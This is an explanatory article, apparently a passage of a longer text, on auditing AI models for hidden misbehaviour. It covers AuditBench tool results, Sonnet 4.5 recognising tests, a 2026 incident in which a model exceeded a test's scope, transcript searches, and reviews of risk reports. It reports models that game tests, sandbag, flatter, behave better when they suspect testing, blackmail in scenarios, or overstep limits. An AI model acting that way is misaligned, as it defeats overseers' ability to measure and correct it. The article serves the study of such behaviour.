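| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply whose first words are supplied, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the replies at once. Without it, the three tools were no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came from using them widely and systematically.

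Five of the tools used the target's activations. Two steered the target, one towards honesty and one towards confession, using the difference between its activations on contrasting prompts. The other three read activations from 50 general questions, using a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe activations in words. None of the five traced how one prompt led to one answer, so the benchmark doesn't measure how useful attribution graphs would be.

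The five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and were then trained to imitate evasive answers. On models that had learned it from conversations before the same training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO instead, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 for those that had learned from conversations. The four groups are the same size, so the changes nearly cancel, and an auditor who saw only the overall average would conclude that the tools make no difference.

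The most worrying results came from the models trained on conversations and then with KTO, where the average success rate was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues note that nobody knows which of these training methods produces models most like a future model with a hidden problem of its own.

Internal tools sometimes made the difference between success and failure. One model had learned to be sceptical whenever a conversation turned to specific AI laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. The researchers picked this example from 672 combinations of model and tool, and a gap that large could occasionally appear by luck. Luck is less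 likely here because the investigator's questions followed directly from the features. However, two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 runs, so the activations weren't necessary for identifying the behaviour.

None of the internal tools helped with models that praise everything an Anthropic researcher shows them but treat other people normally. If none of the 50 general questions involved anyone from Anthropic, this is expected, because a statistic can't reveal a behaviour that depends on a condition missing from its sample, as with the model that recommended Bird Labs only to enterprise customers. The tool that writes the user's next message exposed the condition immediately, because the target kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool and the helper, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

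### Good clues and wrong guesses

A tool can provide the right clue and still not help, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. This matters for many of the results in this field, because a probe with an excellent AUROC or a readable list of features is only useful in an audit if somebody draws the right conclusion from it.

In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had a tool to make the target continue plain text, it never used the tool. When it could supply the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

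Other tools led the investigator away from the real behaviour. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. Petri's summaries had a similar effect. Petri mostly tests dramatic situations, such as opportunities for sabotage, and investigators who read its summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those who didn't. Half of those with the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Investigators with the summaries identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they identified a model's withholding of information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

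The hardest step was often turning a clue into a hypothesis. For the model that writes code to pass only the known tests, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. The feature was closely related to the behaviour, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. The same problem occurred with behavioural evidence. Petri's summaries described exactly how a model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this growing enthusiasm for flattery.

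A better investigator might close much of this gap. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper software to matter less as agents improve. The 58% figure is therefore a poor guide to what the best models could do now. However, the planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training leaves a readable shift in activations like the one Minder and colleagues found.

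### Does the model behave because it suspects a test?

Auditors of a released model don't know in advance whether there is anything to find. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so an auditor could see a perfect test record and learn little about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on safety tests released with the model, Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal representations at different points in training, over several sets of prompts. Some features that appeared to represent artificial or test-like situations had grown stronger. These features were active, for example, on a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

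The researchers then suppressed these features, as described in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. The model remarked much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests had become more salient during training, and that this recognition "influences some of its alignment-relevant behavior, even when not explicitly verbalized".

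Even with the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, and Anthropic did not conclude that it was secretly misaligned. But the company's ordinary test scores must have been somewhat too favourable, at least in the scenarios where suppression made the model behave worse. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the low rates of deception it had measured (Fortune, 2025).

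The comparison over many prompts identified candidate features, but it couldn't show that they affected the model's behavior. Suppressing the features showed that they did, and repeating this over many scenarios measured the size of the effect. An auditor who only counted how often the model's output mentioned being tested would have missed recognition that didn't appear in the output. The later blackmail experiment with the Jacobian lens, on the same model, gave a similar result.

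However, suppression puts the model in an unusual internal state, and the scenario it reads is still artificial. The resulting rate is probably a better warning than the original score, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail a real executive.

### One transcript, or 481 million

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the transcript of one of these nine runs in depth and then the other eight transcripts.

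Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. That supports a claim about how often this happens in this test, with these settings. It is weak evidence about ordinary users, who rarely ask a model to break into anything and normally get the version with safeguards.

Reading one transcript closely can show how events unfolded in that run. But a transcript records only what the model wrote and did, so it isn't a trace in the sense used here. The written reasoning may not match the computation, as with the maths problem where Claude worked backwards from a suggested answer. To explain why the model crossed a line, an auditor could restart the run just before that step and sample it many times, then change one activation or one sentence of the prompt. The 34 runs in which the model stayed within bounds would be useful for comparison.

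Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases and suggests what to change first in an experiment. In all four, Claude had instructions stating that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude may have carried on because it believed the instructions. If so, features for "simulation" could have made it behave worse here, although similar features made Sonnet 4.5 behave better in the blackmail scenario. An auditor therefore can't assume that suppressing such features always reveals a more dangerous model, and would have to run the experiment for each situation.

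Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. Its second search covered roughly 481 million. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic searched every transcript in the collection, so sampling error hardly matters. The main limitation is that the search may miss serious incidents. It found all four known ones, but a search that finds only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The result therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the search misses about half. The known cases may also have been easier to find, because Anthropic had already identified them when it ran the larger search. A better check would be to plant realistic fake incidents in the transcripts and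 count how many the search finds.

### METR's review of a claim about risk

A developer eventually has to combine all its evidence into a judgement about the model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low". The report mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. The rating had previously been "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists.

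The first of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's methods for monitoring and assessing them. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim. Anthropic has seen some misbehaviour but no sign of severe hidden misalignment, and that absence is reassuring only if the company would probably have noticed such misalignment.

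Under the earlier rule for imperfect monitors, if a model can hide its failures so well that monitoring catches only one in 1,000, even a million randomly chosen transcripts with no detected failure leave an upper bound of three failures per 1,000 transcripts.

In its list of limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or might recognise tests more often. It considers severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly "very unlikely", but for misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The weaker claim is sensible because a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger is much easier to miss.

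METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published an outside assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

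Internal evidence played little direct part in this judgement. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they describe as relatively lightweight, only on the version of the risk report that Anthropic uses internally, so they did not inspect any activations themselves. None of the eight claims is about a particular mechanism inside the models, although evidence from activations could support some of them. For example, the case against severe hidden misalignment relies partly on Anthropic's alignment assessment, and such assessments can include experiments like the one on Sonnet 4.5.

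METR's reason for agreeing also becomes less convincing as models become more capable, and it assumes that tests reveal what a model can do. In another blind audit that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. A developer that relies on a model's limited abilities as evidence of safety should check that the limits are real, and internal evidence might help with that.

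Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that its feedback did not change the conclusions. METR expects different terms in future, since Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI made a similar promise, and in November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the promised access.

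### Can looking inside give high confidence?

Interpretability is appealing as evidence of safety because a model can give a misleading answer more easily than it can hide every sign of the underlying computation. But many researchers doubt that interpretability alone can give high confidence that a model is safe. Finding a dangerous mechanism is definite evidence, but finding none may only mean that the method missed it, as with attribution graphs.

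AuditBench makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour. They use a tool that detects such behaviours with probability D and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, then

remaining chance = 0.1 × (1 − D) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − D) + 0.9]

The chance falls from 10% to 4.5% with the benchmark's best overall success rate, 58%. It falls only to 8% with the average rate on the hardest models, 22%, and to 1.5% with the best rate on any group of models, 86.6%. To reduce the chance to one in 1,000, the tool would have to detect more than 99% of dangerous behaviours, including kinds that nobody has thought to plant in a test model.

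Defenders of interpretability can fairly reply that no kind of evidence gives high confidence, so this isn't a special failing of interpretability. The 58% and 86.6% figures both came from a tool that only prompts the model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them.

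A more constructive response is to use several methods in the hope that they miss different things. Suppose prompting misses 42% of dangerous behaviours and an internal tool misses 50%. If their failures are independent, both miss 21% of these behaviours, and clean results from both reduce a 10% chance that the model has such a behaviour to 2.3%. If the internal tool finds only what prompting would have found anyway, the chance is 4.5%, the same as after a clean result from prompting alone.

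The evidence is mixed on whether internal tools and questioning fail independently. In AuditBench, KTO training made models harder to question and also made internal tools less useful, which suggests that both can fail on the same models. Prompting tools also found the sparse autoencoder's best example more often than the autoencoder did. But every planted behaviour in the benchmark shows up in the model's replies if the investigator asks the right question. Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests without saying so is a better example of what internal evidence can add, because good behaviour during a test looks the same whatever the reason for it.

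Auditors could resolve more of these questions by measuring how often each method fails, and on which models. Models with planted faults are a good start, but faults that develop during ordinary training may be harder to find. The incidents of 2026 provide a few examples of such faults. An auditor could give investigators the models involved, without the transcripts, and see whether any investigator finds the problem.
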